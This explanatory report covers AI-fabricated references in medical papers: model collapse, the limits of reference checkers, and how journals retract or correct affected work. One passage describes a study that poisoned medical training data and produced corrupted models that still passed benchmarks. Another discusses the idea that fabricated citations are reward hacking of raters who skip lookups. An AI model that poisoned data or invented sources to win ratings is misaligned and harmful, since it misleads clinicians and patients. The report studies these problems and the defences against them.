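New papers join the medical literature without replacing old ones, so experiments that mix real and synthetic text are more informative about it. He et al. ran such an experiment with GPT-2 and 5,000 chest X-ray reports per generation. Wang used GPT-2 and encyclopedia text in a chain of seven generations. The table gives the perplexity on real text at the end of each chain.

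| Share of synthetic text in training | He and colleagues, X-ray reports | Wang, encyclopedia text |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | About 5.4 (starting level) | 33.5 |
| 25% | 6.2 | 34.4 |
| 50% | 6.8 | 35.9 |
| 75% | 8.2 | 38.6 |
| 100% | 211.5 | 126.9 |

Both series rise slowly up to three-quarters synthetic text and then jump. The size of the jump in the X-ray reports is uncertain because the spread of the results was almost as large as their average. In Wang's experiment, training on one-quarter synthetic text raised perplexity by less than 3% after seven generations. When he repeated the test with Shakespeare's writing, half-synthetic text raised perplexity from 33.6 to 37.6, while entirely synthetic text raised it to 220.8.

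He and colleagues also tried adding more synthetic reports instead of real ones. Using up to 25,000 synthetic reports per generation instead of 5,000 made the model worse, raising its perplexity to 346.6. Filtering the training data to keep the synthetic reports that most resembled real ones and the least typical real reports helped a little. With 25% real text, filtering raised the vocabulary of the model's output from 43 words to 93 but barely changed the perplexity.

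Even 93 words is a tiny vocabulary for reports that originally used thousands. Mixing in real text preserved the model's ability to predict real reports much better than it preserved the variety of its writing. He and colleagues conclude that half to three quarters of the training text may need to be real, though they add that the threshold could differ in other settings.

Older work points the same way, with one important dissent. In 2024 Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested keeping the original data and adding synthetic data to it. Wang says this slows the decline but doesn't always prevent it, though their paper is titled "Breaking the Curse of Recursion". Dohmatob and colleagues, however, proved mathematically that even a small fraction of synthetic data can trigger collapse. Wang's measurements don't refute this, since his contaminated chains were still slowly getting worse when he stopped,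 but they suggest that a small fraction does little damage over a few generations.

Wang also describes the loop with the mathematics of epidemics. Models contaminate collections of text, and contaminated collections then affect new models. His reproduction number tells whether contamination grows (above 1) or dies out (below 1):

R₀ = √( β_D β_M ÷ ((γ_D + μ_D)(γ_M + μ_M)) )

Here β_D is the rate at which models contaminate collections, and β_M is the rate at which contaminated collections affect models. The γ terms are the rates at which people clean collections and retrain models, and the μ terms are the rates at which collections and models go out of use. Wang's middle scenario gives 2.62, and his other two give 1.10 and 6.63. He calls the inputs illustrative, and several are rough guesses, so these numbers are not real-world measurements.

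The formula is still useful for thinking about an individual fabricated reference. For the reference to spread through training, a model trained on it must reproduce it. The results of Topaz and colleagues suggest that this seldom happens. If β_M were a hundred times smaller than in Wang's middle scenario, R₀ would fall to 0.26, and the reference would eventually stop spreading through training. It could still spread when people copy it from one paper to another.

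If training on AI-generated text does harm future medical models, ordinary AI-written prose is a much more likely cause than invented references. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that 89% of PMC research papers from December 2025 had some AI-assisted text. A paper counts even if its author only had a chatbot polish a few paragraphs, so the share of words written by a model may be lower, and the data and ideas may be entirely human.

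### How little misinformation can change a model

A small amount of false text can matter if it is concentrated. In *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Alber, Yang and colleagues described an experiment that planted medical misinformation in a popular training dataset. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on the US government health agency AHRQ's PSNet site, calls it a simulated attack. According to NYU Langone, the New York medical centre where some of the researchers work, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm.

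The corrupted models did about as well as clean ones on the standard tests for medical models. These tests are largely exam questions, which a model can answer correctly while still giving harmful advice on a few subjects. A developer who relied on test scores would not have detected the corruption.

Alber and colleagues also built a defence that compares a model's answers with a database of established medical relationships, such as which drug treats which disease. *Don't Trust Doctor LLM*, a news report on the study, says that it caught around nine tenths of the harmful content. Because this kind of screening checks claims and not sources, it would let through a true statement with an invented reference attached.

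### The dose of fabricated references

Comparing fabricated references with Alber's 0.001% requires estimating their share of training text. The starting point is the 0.27% from Zhao and colleagues, whose PMC sample averages 51 references per paper. If each reference takes up about 30 words, the list has around 1,500 words, a fifth of a 7,500-word paper. A year of new papers makes up roughly a fifteenth of PMC. The share of PMC articles in a general corpus is unknown, and the last row assumes a twentieth.

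| Text | Assumption | Fabricated references as a share of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Reference lists in PMC papers from August 2025 | None beyond the estimate by Zhao and colleagues | 0.27% |
| Full text of those papers | References are a fifth of the words | 0.05% |
| All of PMC | One year of papers at this rate | 0.004% |
| A general training corpus | PMC supplies a twentieth of the text | 0.0002% |

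A model trained only on PMC would therefore receive about four times the dose that changed Alber's models, and a general chatbot about a fifth of it. Two more years of papers at the same rate would triple both figures. Using the Lancet audit's rate, about twenty times lower than Zhao's, would shrink all of these estimates. The calculation could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

The row for PMC is less alarming for fabricated references than it looks, because Alber and colleagues planted false medical claims on subjects they chose. Fabricated references are scattered across medicine, each with a different title, and many of them make no claim. A thousand texts claiming that a vaccine is dangerous push a model toward that claim, whereas a thousand invented titles on different subjects push it in no particular direction. They only teach it what references look like, which it learns from real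 ones anyway.

A share as small as 0.0002% is also no reason to dismiss the problem, because Alber's result shows that the overall share is a poor guide to harm. A few false papers can change what a model learns about a subject with few papers, and models fabricate most on those subjects. The 18 invented references on urinary diversion surgery could be a noticeable part of a model's training data on that technique, though the same number would be negligible in the literature on depression.

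Language models may also repeat the same false claim in many papers and attach a different invented reference each time. The references would appear in an audit as scattered fabrications, but a later model's training data would contain one claim with apparently independent support. Researchers could check how often this happens by comparing the sentences that cite fabricated references, but nobody appears to have done so.

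No published study appears to have trained a medical model on literature with a realistic share of fabricated references. Alber and colleagues planted deliberate falsehoods, He and colleagues replaced all the real text, and Bhandari and Lingthep replaced all the answers. These experiments show what training can do to a model under harsh conditions. At the level of fabrication found in journals, the harm could range from none to enough to matter on a few neglected subjects.

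### What works against the loop

Newer models fabricate fewer references, but in the available data this has not yet reduced the number published. Zhao and colleagues found no sign that the rise was levelling off, even as developers improved their models and added search.

How far the rate will fall depends on why models fabricate references. If the cause is missing knowledge, larger models and better search should remove most of the fabrication. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) discusses another explanation, that the later training on ratings encourages fabrication because a rater who does not look up the sources will score an invented reference as highly as a real one. If so, neither making models larger nor cleaning the literature would be enough to solve the problem.

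Developers can also filter their training data. Fabricated references are easier to filter than most errors because software can look up each title and remove those that match nothing, though this also removes some obscure real works. False sentences in the body of a paper are much harder to find. Alber's experiment suggests that developers should care more about these sentences, particularly where several papers repeat them.

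Searching when it answers makes a model less dependent on its training text, but also exposes it to contaminated text sooner. Chatbots repeated the invented eye disease bixonimania within weeks, whereas an error in a training corpus has no effect until the next model. For a doctor using a chatbot with search today, a false document in the search results is probably a bigger risk than anything the model learned from invented references.

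## How automated reference checks work and where they fail

Software can look up fifty references in a few minutes, while a person needs hours, so publishers and conference organisers increasingly use it for the first check. Most checkers work much like the one used in the Lancet audit, in which 91% of flagged references were fabricated. Other checkers may not do as well, because every step of the process can miss fabricated references or flag genuine ones.

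### The procedure

1. The software extracts the reference list from the manuscript, which is usually a PDF.
2. It splits each reference into authors, title, journal, year and identifier.
3. If there is a DOI or PMID, it fetches the official record and compares it with the reference.
4. If there is no identifier, or the record does not match, it searches a database for the title and measures how closely the best result resembles it.
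5. It repeats the search in other databases.
6. It passes any reference that is still unmatched to a person.

Many checkers measure the resemblance between two titles with the Levenshtein distance. This is the smallest number of characters that somebody would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one title into the other. The score is

similarity = 1 − (distance ÷ length of the longer title)

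so identical titles score 1. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, applied this measure to 17,842 papers from computational linguistics conferences. They treated a reference as suspect if no title in their databases scored at least 0.9.

The invented Schleider review would fail that test, because the real 2025 review with a similar title scores only about two thirds.

A loose matching rule could let a fabricated reference through. *CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026) describes a free program that counts a work as existing if its best match scores above 50 out of 100. The program also lowers its confidence for each mismatch and lists the problems, so users have to read the details as well as the verdict.

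### What each step misses

Extracting references from a paper can fail without anyone noticing. Sakai and colleagues found that GROBID, a program for reading reference lists, often stopped where a list continued onto a new page, and sometimes returned about 10 references from a paper that had 50. A checker that relied on it could clear such a paper after checking only a fifth of its references. Extraction can also cause false alarms. In the computing education audit, *Testing Our Foundations*, the most frequent problem was an apparent mismatch between the publisher's data file and the reference as printed in the paper.

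Checking only whether a reference's DOI works catches few bad references. For *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) built a test set of 2,526 references, mostly to machine learning papers, and corrupted more than half of them in various ways. A program that tested only whether the DOI worked caught 22% of the bad references. It accepted any invented title paired with another paper's working DOI. Linardon and colleagues found this combination in most of GPT-4o's fabricated references that had a DOI.

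Comparing titles can flag a real reference or pass a false one. If an author leaves the 40-character subtitle off a real 100-character title, the reference scores 0.6 and the checker flags it. If a language model copies the full title but changes "children" to "adults", the change takes seven edits, so the false title scores 0.93 and passes.

A search by title alone also accepts a real title with invented authors. Kim and colleagues found that swapped author lists and slightly altered titles were the hardest errors for almost every model they tested. Comparing the authors as well helps but creates new false alarms. CheckIfExist, for instance, treats a name as possibly fabricated if it is missing from any of the three databases the tool compares, so a real co-author missing from one database counts against the reference.

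No database covers everything. Jung and colleagues warn that automated screening can miss books, websites, guidelines, grey literature and unindexed journals, and that a failed search should lead to a manual check, not count as proof of fabrication. CiteWell, a reference manager that Jin, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe in *Comparison of reference management software with new artificial intelligence-based tools*, validates references only against PubMed, so its users have to check books and conference papers themselves. EndNote, Zotero and Mendeley do not check whether a reference exists.

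Searching several databases helps only if a reference must be missing from all of them before the checker flags it. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, language models with search tools tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 43% of genuine references when it could look them up, more than three times its rate without lookup.

Adding Google Scholar brings the opposite risk, because a checker that accepts its citation-only entries will pass some fabricated references. If the checker ignores those entries, it will flag old books that exist only in print.

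Automated checks are also less reliable for new papers. Kim and colleagues tested models on papers from 2024 and 2025, many of them too new to have been in the models' training data. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 76% of the genuine ones, compared with 41% for older papers. Searching only partly solves this, because databases also take time to add new papers.

### Why most flagged manuscripts are sound

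Suppose a checker wrongly flags 0.5% of genuine references. If a manuscript has 50 references, all genuine, the chance that the checker flags none of them is 0.995 to the power of 50, or 78%. The checker would therefore wrongly flag 22% of such manuscripts.

If 2% of manuscripts contain a fabricated reference and the checker catches 95% of these, then out of 1,000 manuscripts, 20 are affected and the checker flags 19 of them. It also flags 217 of the 980 clean ones. Only 19 of the 236 flagged manuscripts, or 8%, contain a fabricated reference. An editor who rejected every flagged manuscript would turn away more than 11 clean ones for each affected one.

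Even if the checker caught all 20 affected manuscripts, this would barely change. For at least half of the flagged manuscripts to be affected, the checker would have to flag no more than about one genuine reference in 2,500.

These assumptions are close to what Sakai and colleagues found. Their software flagged 0.55% of 741,656 references, in 2,950 papers (16.5%). Checking by hand, they confirmed at least one nonexistent reference in 295 papers, a tenth of those flagged. They checked only references that mentioned arXiv or the field's main conferences, which are easy to look up. A medical bibliography with older books and regional journals could easily produce more false alarms.

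The number of flags is a good guide to which papers to check first. Sakai and colleagues confirmed a fabricated reference in 5% of papers with one flag, 61% of those with four, and all ten papers with nine or more. But an editor who checked only papers with at least four flags would look at 77 papers and find 59 of the 295 affected ones. As in medicine, most affected papers have only one or two fabricated references, and these papers are hard to tell apart from false alarms.

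The worked example also assumes that false alarms are spread randomly across manuscripts, but they probably cluster in those that cite many books or non-English journals. If so, fewer clean manuscripts get flagged, but the same authors come under suspicion each time they submit.

### How the tools compare

Badalova and Mayr, of the German social science institute GESIS, ran the most independent comparison. They tested five open tools, none of which they had built, on 104 references from three documents, after checking each reference by hand. Thirty-three references had problems, from untraceable works to wrong DOIs. RefChecker found 32 of these, the most of any tool, but also wrongly flagged 36 of the 71 genuine references. The sample is small, and 26 of the 33 bad references came from one document, so small differences between tools mean little. Two of the tools, HalRef and HalluCiteChecker,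 were made for computational linguistics and would probably do worse on medical papers.

In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested GPTZero's commercial checker, several language models and a system of their own on two sets of references. They made the false references in the first set by altering real ones, and GPTZero's checker wrongly flagged 17% of the genuine references in that set. They collected the second set from actual papers and preprints, and there the checker wrongly flagged 47% of the genuine references. GPT-5.2's false alarm rate rose from 0% on the first set to 48% on the second. Real bibliographies are much untidier than the clean records people usually build tests from, so a good score on artificial errors is weak evidence that a tool will work in an editorial office.

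GPTZero's checker cannot have a 47% false-alarm rate in every use, though. Naddaf and Quill report that the company screened more than 700,000 references in submissions to ICLR 2026, a large AI conference, and flagged 9,000 for manual checks. Even if all 9,000 were real, the false-alarm rate there was at most about 1.3%. GPTZero may have used a stricter threshold for the conference, or Shi and colleagues may have collected unusually difficult references. They also labelled a real work as fake if its details were wrong, which GPTZero may not do.

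Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *CiteCheck*, tested a checker that their company, FirstPrinciples, developed. It finds the closest real publication and has a language model score the match from 0 to 10. They used 982 physics references. GPT-4o-mini had turned about a third of these into invented papers and added small errors to another third. CiteCheck's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 98.3 out of 100 for the invented papers and 81.7 for the small errors. It classified 88.9% of references correctly overall, against 83.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with web search and worked examples. Results would probably be lower in medicine, because physicists post most of their papers on arXiv, where software can find them easily.

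Kim and colleagues also had twelve language models judge references from memory. Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely raised a false alarm but caught only 48% of the bad references, while DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91% but wrongly flagged 70% of the genuine ones. Rewording the prompt changed a model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. Their best results came from a program that searches databases first and sends only unclear cases to a language model. But they wrote that program alongside the test and describe its score as an upper bound.

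| Checker | Who ran the test | Bad references caught | Genuine references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | Badalova and Mayr | 97% | 51% |
| CheckIfExist | Badalova and Mayr | 94% | 48% |
| Hallucinator | Badalova and Mayr | 88% | 39% |
| HalRef | Badalova and Mayr | 73% | 75% |
| HalluCiteChecker | Badalova and Mayr | 55% | 28% |
| GPTZero's checker | Shi and colleagues, references from actual papers | 72% | 47% |
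| CiteAudit | Shi and colleagues, its developers | 95% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 from memory | Kim and colleagues | 92% | 16% |
| Database program, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kim and colleagues, its developers | 99% | 4% |

The two lowest false-alarm rates in the table come from developers who tested their own systems. Even these rates are too high for screening whole manuscripts, because a checker that wrongly flags 4% of genuine references would flag about 87% of clean manuscripts with 50 references. Test sets contain more difficult cases than ordinary bibliographies, so the rate in an editorial office could be much lower, as it was at ICLR. Developers have also released stronger models since these tests.

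Less is known about how accurate other tools are. Abbonato's paper on CheckIfExist gives no accuracy figures. Cabanac developed bibCheck with the French national research agency CNRS, whose scientists can use it for free to find nonexistent and retracted references. Nobody appears to have published a test of bibCheck.

The public evidence on Veracity is a hand check by *Nature* of the publications that the tool rated most suspicious. The check confirmed problems in about two thirds of them but did not measure how many affected publications the tool had ranked lower. The tool had wrongly flagged some genuine references because journals format references differently.

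### Screening at submission

Frontiers flags 5% of manuscripts, but its in-house tool looks for irrelevant and retracted sources as well as fabricated references, so the figure doesn't show how many manuscripts contain fabricated references. The publisher's head of research integrity told Naddaf and Quill that the combined checks make it hard to say how common any one problem is.

Alison Johnston's 25% rejection rate for fake references is more informative because she checks the suspicious ones herself. She finds them with the plagiarism detector iThenticate. A genuine reference normally appears in other papers' bibliographies in nearly the same words, so she looks for references that only partly match published ones. Her figure comes from one journal in one month, and medical journals may see far fewer fake references. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, the preprint server for social sciences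 and law had by far the highest excess of unmatched references.

IOP Publishing, a physics publisher, uses Veracity to screen submissions to all the journals it owns, but has not said how many it flags. Badalova and Mayr report that organisers of ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference, checked accepted papers shortly before publication and found references to nonexistent works in more than 100 of them.

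Medical journals have published even fewer figures. Sabine Kleinert, a senior editor at *The Lancet*, described the journal's screening in an interview by 林 (2026), *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编*. When a manuscript arrives, software looks for references it cannot verify in databases, and editors check further during review. She said existing tools cannot reliably recognise convincing AI-generated references, but gave no numbers.

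The *Science* journals also use automated checks and had found no fabricated references in their published papers, according to a STAT report that 李 and 梅 (2026) cite in *谁的锅？*. That is reassuring only to the extent that the checks work. No medical publisher appears to have reported how many flagged manuscripts contained a fabricated reference, which editors would need to know to judge whether a tool catches enough of them to justify its false alarms.

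### Checking whether a source supports a claim

A program can confirm that a study exists using its title and a good database. Checking that the study supports a claim takes more work, because someone has to obtain the full text, which may be behind a paywall, find the relevant passage and compare it with the citing sentence. Jung and colleagues rate the potential for automation as high for confirming that a reference with an identifier exists, and low to moderate for judging whether it supports the claim.

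Language models often cite real papers that do not fully support what they write. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, who tested seven models that are now old. Between 50% and 90% of the models' answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements had no support.

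*OpenBioRQ* (2026) reports a similar test with newer models on unsolved biomedical research questions. An AI judge examined 4,649 citations whose identifiers led to real papers, so all of them would have passed a check for existence. The judge rated the cited paper as supporting the claim in 37.4% of cases, partly supporting it in 46.7% and not supporting it in 15.9%.

The share of cited papers that did not support the claim was 10.6% when a second AI model judged them, a third lower than the first judge's figure, so the measurement depends heavily on the judge. The test also showed no detectable link between unsupporting citations and the quality of the rest of the answer, so readers cannot assume that the references in a well-grounded answer are sound.

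Giving a model access to PubMed does not reliably make it better at judging biomedical and health claims. Deka and Singh (2026), in *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, compared models on five collections of such claims. Articles retrieved from PubMed helped the models judge claims from research abstracts, but could distract them on broader public health claims, where a search can return papers that are on topic but do not settle the question.

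People will have to do much of this checking for now, and they can check only a sample of references. *Against Moral Panic and Citation Fiction* proposes that journals check a few references after provisionally accepting a paper, choosing some at random and others because they are cited for important claims. Editors would check whether each source exists and supports the claim.

Spot checks are much better at finding unsupported claims than fabricated references. If 8% of citations are not supported by their source, as Baethge and Jergas estimate for the medical literature, checking five at random gives about a one in three chance of finding one. If one of 50 references is fabricated, five random checks have only a one in ten chance of finding it. It therefore makes sense to have software check that every reference exists and to save editors' time for the claims that matter most. Jung and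 colleagues propose a similar workflow, but nobody has yet tested its accuracy or how much work it would create.

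## Retractions and corrections

By February 2026, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the 2,810 papers in which Topaz and colleagues had found fabricated references. Journals had corrected, retracted or added a warning to the remaining 45 or so. Topaz told ThePrint that "most people assume someone is checking, but actual action remains very rare".

If PMC added papers at a steady rate, about three quarters of the affected papers had come out since January 2025, less than 14 months before the audit ended. Journals often take longer than that to retract a paper. Publishers probably did not know about most of the false references, because nobody had searched for them on this scale before.

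The audit may also have missed some corrections. According to Retraction Watch, the team relied on the Retraction Watch Database and other sources. The database covers retractions thoroughly, but in May 2026 Retraction Watch warned users that it records corrections and expressions of concern mainly when they relate to a retraction, a blog post or a high-profile study. Unless the other sources filled this gap, the audit could have counted a paper as having no action even though the journal had corrected a false reference in it. The share of papers without any action may therefore be a little lower than 98.4%.

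Nobody appears to have published a newer count. All five publishers in *Nature*'s analysis told Naddaf and Quill that they intended to investigate the publications it flagged, and Taylor & Francis was already looking into some. Eight months later, none of the five appears to have reported results.

### How a published paper gets corrected

Somebody first has to notice a false reference and report it. A reader can write to the editor or the publisher, as Jessica Waite did about the ileostomy paper, or post a comment on PubPeer. Some people do this systematically. Michał Wójcik, who recently completed a PhD in neuroscience in Berlin, uses software to look for mismatched details in references registered with Crossref. He has reported more than 500 papers on PubPeer after checking them by hand.

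The publisher then asks the authors for an explanation. Springer Nature told Retraction Watch that it follows guidance from the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, when handling such reports. Chris Graf, Springer Nature's research integrity director, told Naddaf and Quill that the publisher corrects a paper if the authors can document how the error happened and show that the rest of the work is reliable.

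Publishers may retract a paper if its authors cannot explain false references. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes an editorial about academic freedom in the *Journal of Further and Higher Education*, written by the journal's two editors and its deputy editor. At least nine of its 31 references named nonexistent articles or gave the wrong journal or authors. Taylor & Francis asked the three for details, but their answers did not resolve its concerns, and it retracted the editorial in November 2026.

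The paper normally stays online during the inquiry, and readers may see no warning. Guillaume Cabanac told Naddaf and Quill that a paper with hallucinated references is like a plane flying with bolts that do not exist. He thinks publishers should promptly issue an expression of concern before choosing between a correction and a retraction.

Publishers rarely act quickly. Retraction Watch's *Publisher to issue corrections to papers with fake references* gives figures from PubPeer's new public dashboard, which covers faults of every kind. Readers had commented on 20,784 papers on PubPeer before journals retracted them, about a third of the 59,843 papers retracted since the site opened in October 2012. The median time from the first comment to the retraction was 10 months.

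The median for expressions of concern was 11 months, which is slow for a notice meant to warn readers early. Both medians exclude papers on which no journal ever acted, so anyone who reports a faulty paper should expect to wait longer.

By this standard, action on the audit's papers is not yet overdue, because the *Lancet* published the audit in May 2026 and ten months from then is March 2027. But editors can confirm a fabricated reference much faster than they can investigate suspicious images or patient data. The *International Dental Journal* corrected its reference to Cabanac's work within two months of his report.

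### What happened to eight papers

| Paper | Fabricated references | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Commentary on the ageing brain, *PNAS* | Most of the list | Retracted after 9 months |
| Bias in medical AI, *Journal of Medical Ethics* | Several | Retracted after 8 months |
| Editorial on academic freedom, *Journal of Further and Higher Education* | At least 9 of 31, including some with wrong details | Retracted after 6 months |
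| Fertility in Hong Kong, *China Population and Development Studies* | Some | Retracted after 2 months, at an author's request |
| Ages of football players, *Biology of Sport* | 16 | Publisher plans a correction |
| Carbon emissions of dental practices, *International Dental Journal* | 1 | Corrected 2 months after the report |
| Criticism of PubPeer, *DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences* | 5 of 17 | No update after a year |
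| Psychological burden of an ileostomy, *Digestive Diseases and Sciences* | 12 of 14 | Under investigation in March 2026 |

The number of fabricated references does not predict the outcome in these cases. The football paper has 16 and is due for a correction, while the medical ethics paper had "several" and was retracted. Reporters tend to pick striking cases, so the table can't be used to estimate how often each outcome occurs.

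According to 李 and 梅, the *PNAS* commentary's two authors had PMIDs for their sources and asked Microsoft Copilot to turn the numbers into formatted references. They did not check the result, and most of the dozen or more references in the published list do not appear in public databases. A PMID is only a number, so a model that does not look it up has almost no information about the source.

If the PMIDs were correct, the authors had real sources, and a reference manager could have restored the list in minutes. *PNAS* could then have published a correction. Instead, it retracted the commentary in July 2026. The false references may not have been the only reason, because the journal also objected to a figure that the authors had made with AI, against its rules.

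The medical ethics paper had one author, a high school student who used AI to find and understand sources and did not verify the references. Retraction Watch reports that the journal also found evidence of manipulated peer review, which would normally be reason enough to retract a paper.

The pharmacy journal has been the slowest. Its November 2025 paper criticised PubPeer as vulnerable to misuse and excessive scepticism. Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* (2025) counted five references that do not appear to exist, three with wrong DOIs or links and one to a retracted article. One of the five credits Ivan Oransky, a cofounder of Retraction Watch, with a *Nature* article he never wrote. PubPeer users pointed out the false references shortly after publication, but the journal had still not changed the article in November 2026, according to Retraction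 Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026).

The last author of that paper is the journal's editor-in-chief. The editor-in-chief of *Biology of Sport* co-wrote the football paper, and denied using AI and promised to correct the references after Retraction Watch contacted the journal. Journal editors also wrote the academic freedom editorial. Of these three papers, the first has not been updated, a correction is planned for the football paper, and the editorial was retracted. Editors should not judge their own papers, and a publisher can remove this conflict of interest by taking over the inquiry, as Taylor & Francis did.

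### What retraction data record

Retraction records show how many papers publishers withdrew, how long that took and which reasons they gave. They do not show how many faulty papers remain in print, and the stated reasons include only what the publisher chose to disclose.

Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in the retraction spotlight*, searched the Scopus database in April 2025 and found 335 retracted journal articles about AI. The median time from publication to retraction was 550 days. Journals or outside auditors started 329 of the retractions and authors requested only five, so authors will rarely request retractions for errors of this kind.

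The stated reasons are mostly vague. Compromised peer review was the only reason given in 78 notices (23%). In another 127 (38%), the publisher listed several possible faults and stated only that one or more of them applied. Every list included "inappropriate citations", and another 60 notices named it outright, nearly always alongside other faults. The label could cover irrelevant sources as well as nonexistent ones. Only two notices mention that authors admitted using AI to prepare the article.

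This study covers retracted research about AI, such as image analysis or teaching software, rather than research written with AI. The largest group of articles came out in 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT was released. The study is useful for showing how long retractions take and how little information the notices give, but it contains almost nothing about fabricated references.

*Dissecting AI-related Paper Retraction Across Countries and Institutions* (2026), a single-author preprint, analyzes 3,974 records from the Retraction Watch Database, with a median of 672 days from publication to retraction. It treats a retraction as AI-related if it came after ChatGPT's release and the database marks the paper as containing computer-generated content. It reports that these retractions took about 600 days, compared with more than 1,300 for retractions in the United States and Japan.

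That comparison is weak evidence that journals catch AI-written papers faster. The preprint does not give the number of papers in the AI group. It describes China as one of two fast countries, but its tables show a median of 850 days there. It places one university's cases between 570 and 640 days, but its tables show a median of 1,238. The 3,974 records are also a small part of the database, and the preprint's stated reasons for dropping records, a missing DOI or missing dates, seem unlikely to explain why the rest were left out.

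### Why the database cannot count fabricated references

The Retraction Watch Database assigns each retraction one or more reasons from a fixed list. Fabricated references fall under "Concerns/Issues about Referencing/Attributions", which also covers any other dispute about citations, such as reference stacking (adding citations to raise somebody's citation count). Papers that cite retracted work and papers from paper mills have separate codes.

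Another code marks computer-generated content. Until February 2025 it was called "Randomly Generated Content" and applied to text from programs such as SCIgen, which assembles nonsense papers from templates. The code now also covers text from ChatGPT.

The database's change log, which runs to May 2026, shows no separate code for fabricated references. A researcher could search for papers with both the referencing and the computer-generated codes, but the results would include a paper with chatbot-written prose and irrelevant citations to real works. They would also miss a paper with ten invented references if the notice did not mention AI.

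Even a perfect code would miss some cases. Corrected papers do not add to the retraction count, and the database is not meant to list every correction. Some publishers also remove work without much explanation. Springer Nature decided to retract a machine learning book two weeks after Retraction Watch reported its nonexistent references, and the book's web page then returned a "Page not found" message. Recent papers are missing too, because retractions can be slow. If a journal takes 550 days to retract a paper from late 2025, the retraction will not appear until 2027.

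Topaz and colleagues want research integrity databases to treat fabricated references as a separate category, according to CIDRAP. Researchers could then count the notices each year, compare publishers and see whether journals respond faster over time. The team also wants publishers to screen papers they have already published, and to correct or retract those whose conclusions the false references compromise. Topaz told Retraction Watch that better AI will not remove the fabricated references already in print.

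A new code would help only if publishers wrote clearer notices. The person who enters a retraction into the database can mark a reference as fabricated only if the notice states that the source does not exist. Many notices mention only "concerns about citations", and their entries would be no more informative than they are today.

### Whether to retract or correct

Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of *JAMA* and *JAMA Pediatrics*, wrote a commentary that the *Lancet* published with the audit. They would retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. In their view, every author takes responsibility for the whole paper, and retractions might make other authors check their references more carefully.

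Topaz would retract a paper if its conclusions depend on fabricated references and correct it if it contains one or two incidental ones. David Resnik, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, also told Retraction Watch that the remedy should depend on the reference's role. Mohammad Hosseini adds that a journal must publish a correction even when the false reference made no difference to the findings.

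The dental paper and the urology paper, with one fabricated reference and 18 of 30 respectively, show where these positions lead.

| Position | Dental paper: one incidental reference | Urology paper: 18 of 30 references |
|---|---|---|
| Bauchner and Rivara | Retract | Retract |
| Topaz | Correct | Retract |
| Resnik | Correct | Retract if the results depend on the references |
| Cabanac | Warn readers at once, then correct or retract | Warn readers at once, then correct or retract |

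For the dental paper, Topaz and Resnik have the better answer. One of its authors says the reference did not affect the conclusions. If he is right, a retraction would have led readers to disregard an estimate that was as reliable as before. The harm would be greater for a clinical trial. Suppose a sound trial of 2,000 patients cites one invented source in its introduction. If the journal retracts the trial, later meta-analyses will probably exclude it, and doctors will lose good evidence because of a reference that did not affect the results.

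Bauchner and Rivara's argument about deterrence also depends on enforcement. If publishers act on fewer than one affected paper in fifty, authors have little to fear from even the harshest rule. Prompt corrections that name the false reference would probably make more authors check their references than a few retractions would.

A reader who commented on Retraction Watch's article offers a better defence of strictness. The reader argues that a fabricated reference proves the authors did not read the work they cite, and so no longer trusts anything else in the paper. A single false reference is evidence about only one source, and a chatbot may have inserted it after the authors had checked the list. When 18 of 30 references are false, the argument applies to most of the literature the paper is supposed to build on.

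All three positions on retraction probably support retracting the urology paper, which Topaz uses as his example of a paper to retract. Resnik's test takes more work to apply because an editor has to find out what the 18 references support. If the paper reviews surgical techniques, most of its evidence does not exist. If it reports operations that the authors performed, the results could in principle be valid without the references, but an editor would have good reason to ask for the patient records before believing them.

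The number of retractions depends heavily on which rule journals follow. Under Bauchner and Rivara's rule, they would retract all 2,810 papers in the audit. Under Topaz's, they would retract some of the 246 papers with three or more fabricated references, plus any others whose argument depends on one or two fabricated references. The audit's precision was 91%, so journals that retracted every flagged paper without checking by hand would withdraw roughly 200 papers whose suspect references are real.

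The audit found only part of the problem. PMC's open-access collection grows by nearly 800,000 papers a year. If 1–2% of the 2025 papers contain a fabricated reference, the strict rule would require journals to retract 8,000 to 16,000 of them. Journals in all fields have retracted an average of about 4,200 papers a year since 2012, though far more in some recent years. They could retract 8,000 or more only by handling papers in batches, with no time to ask each author what happened.

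### When references are data

The number of fabricated references can mislead an editor about how serious the fault is. If one of the ten trials in a meta-analysis is invented, the pooled result is wrong until somebody removes that trial and repeats the calculation. An editor who went by the count would see only one fabricated reference and publish a correction.

Resnik and Hosseini argue that invented references can be fabricated data, depending on the type of study. In a laboratory study the data are measurements, but in a systematic review they are the studies the authors found, so inventing a study for a review is much like inventing a patient for a trial. Naddaf and Quill report that the argument covers only references that directly support the findings.

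By this argument, the dental paper's reference to Cabanac was an error to correct and not fabrication of data, because the reference did not serve as data. The urology paper's 18 references would count as fabricated data if the paper is a review whose conclusions rest on them. If it reports on the authors' own patients, the references would mostly be background, however many there were.

Narrative reviews and commentaries, such as the one in *PNAS*, are harder to classify. Their authors collect no data in the usual sense, but their arguments rest entirely on other people's findings. If every reference in such an article counts as data, a single invented source for a minor remark becomes possible misconduct. If only the references behind the main conclusions count, someone has to decide which those are, and reviewers may disagree.

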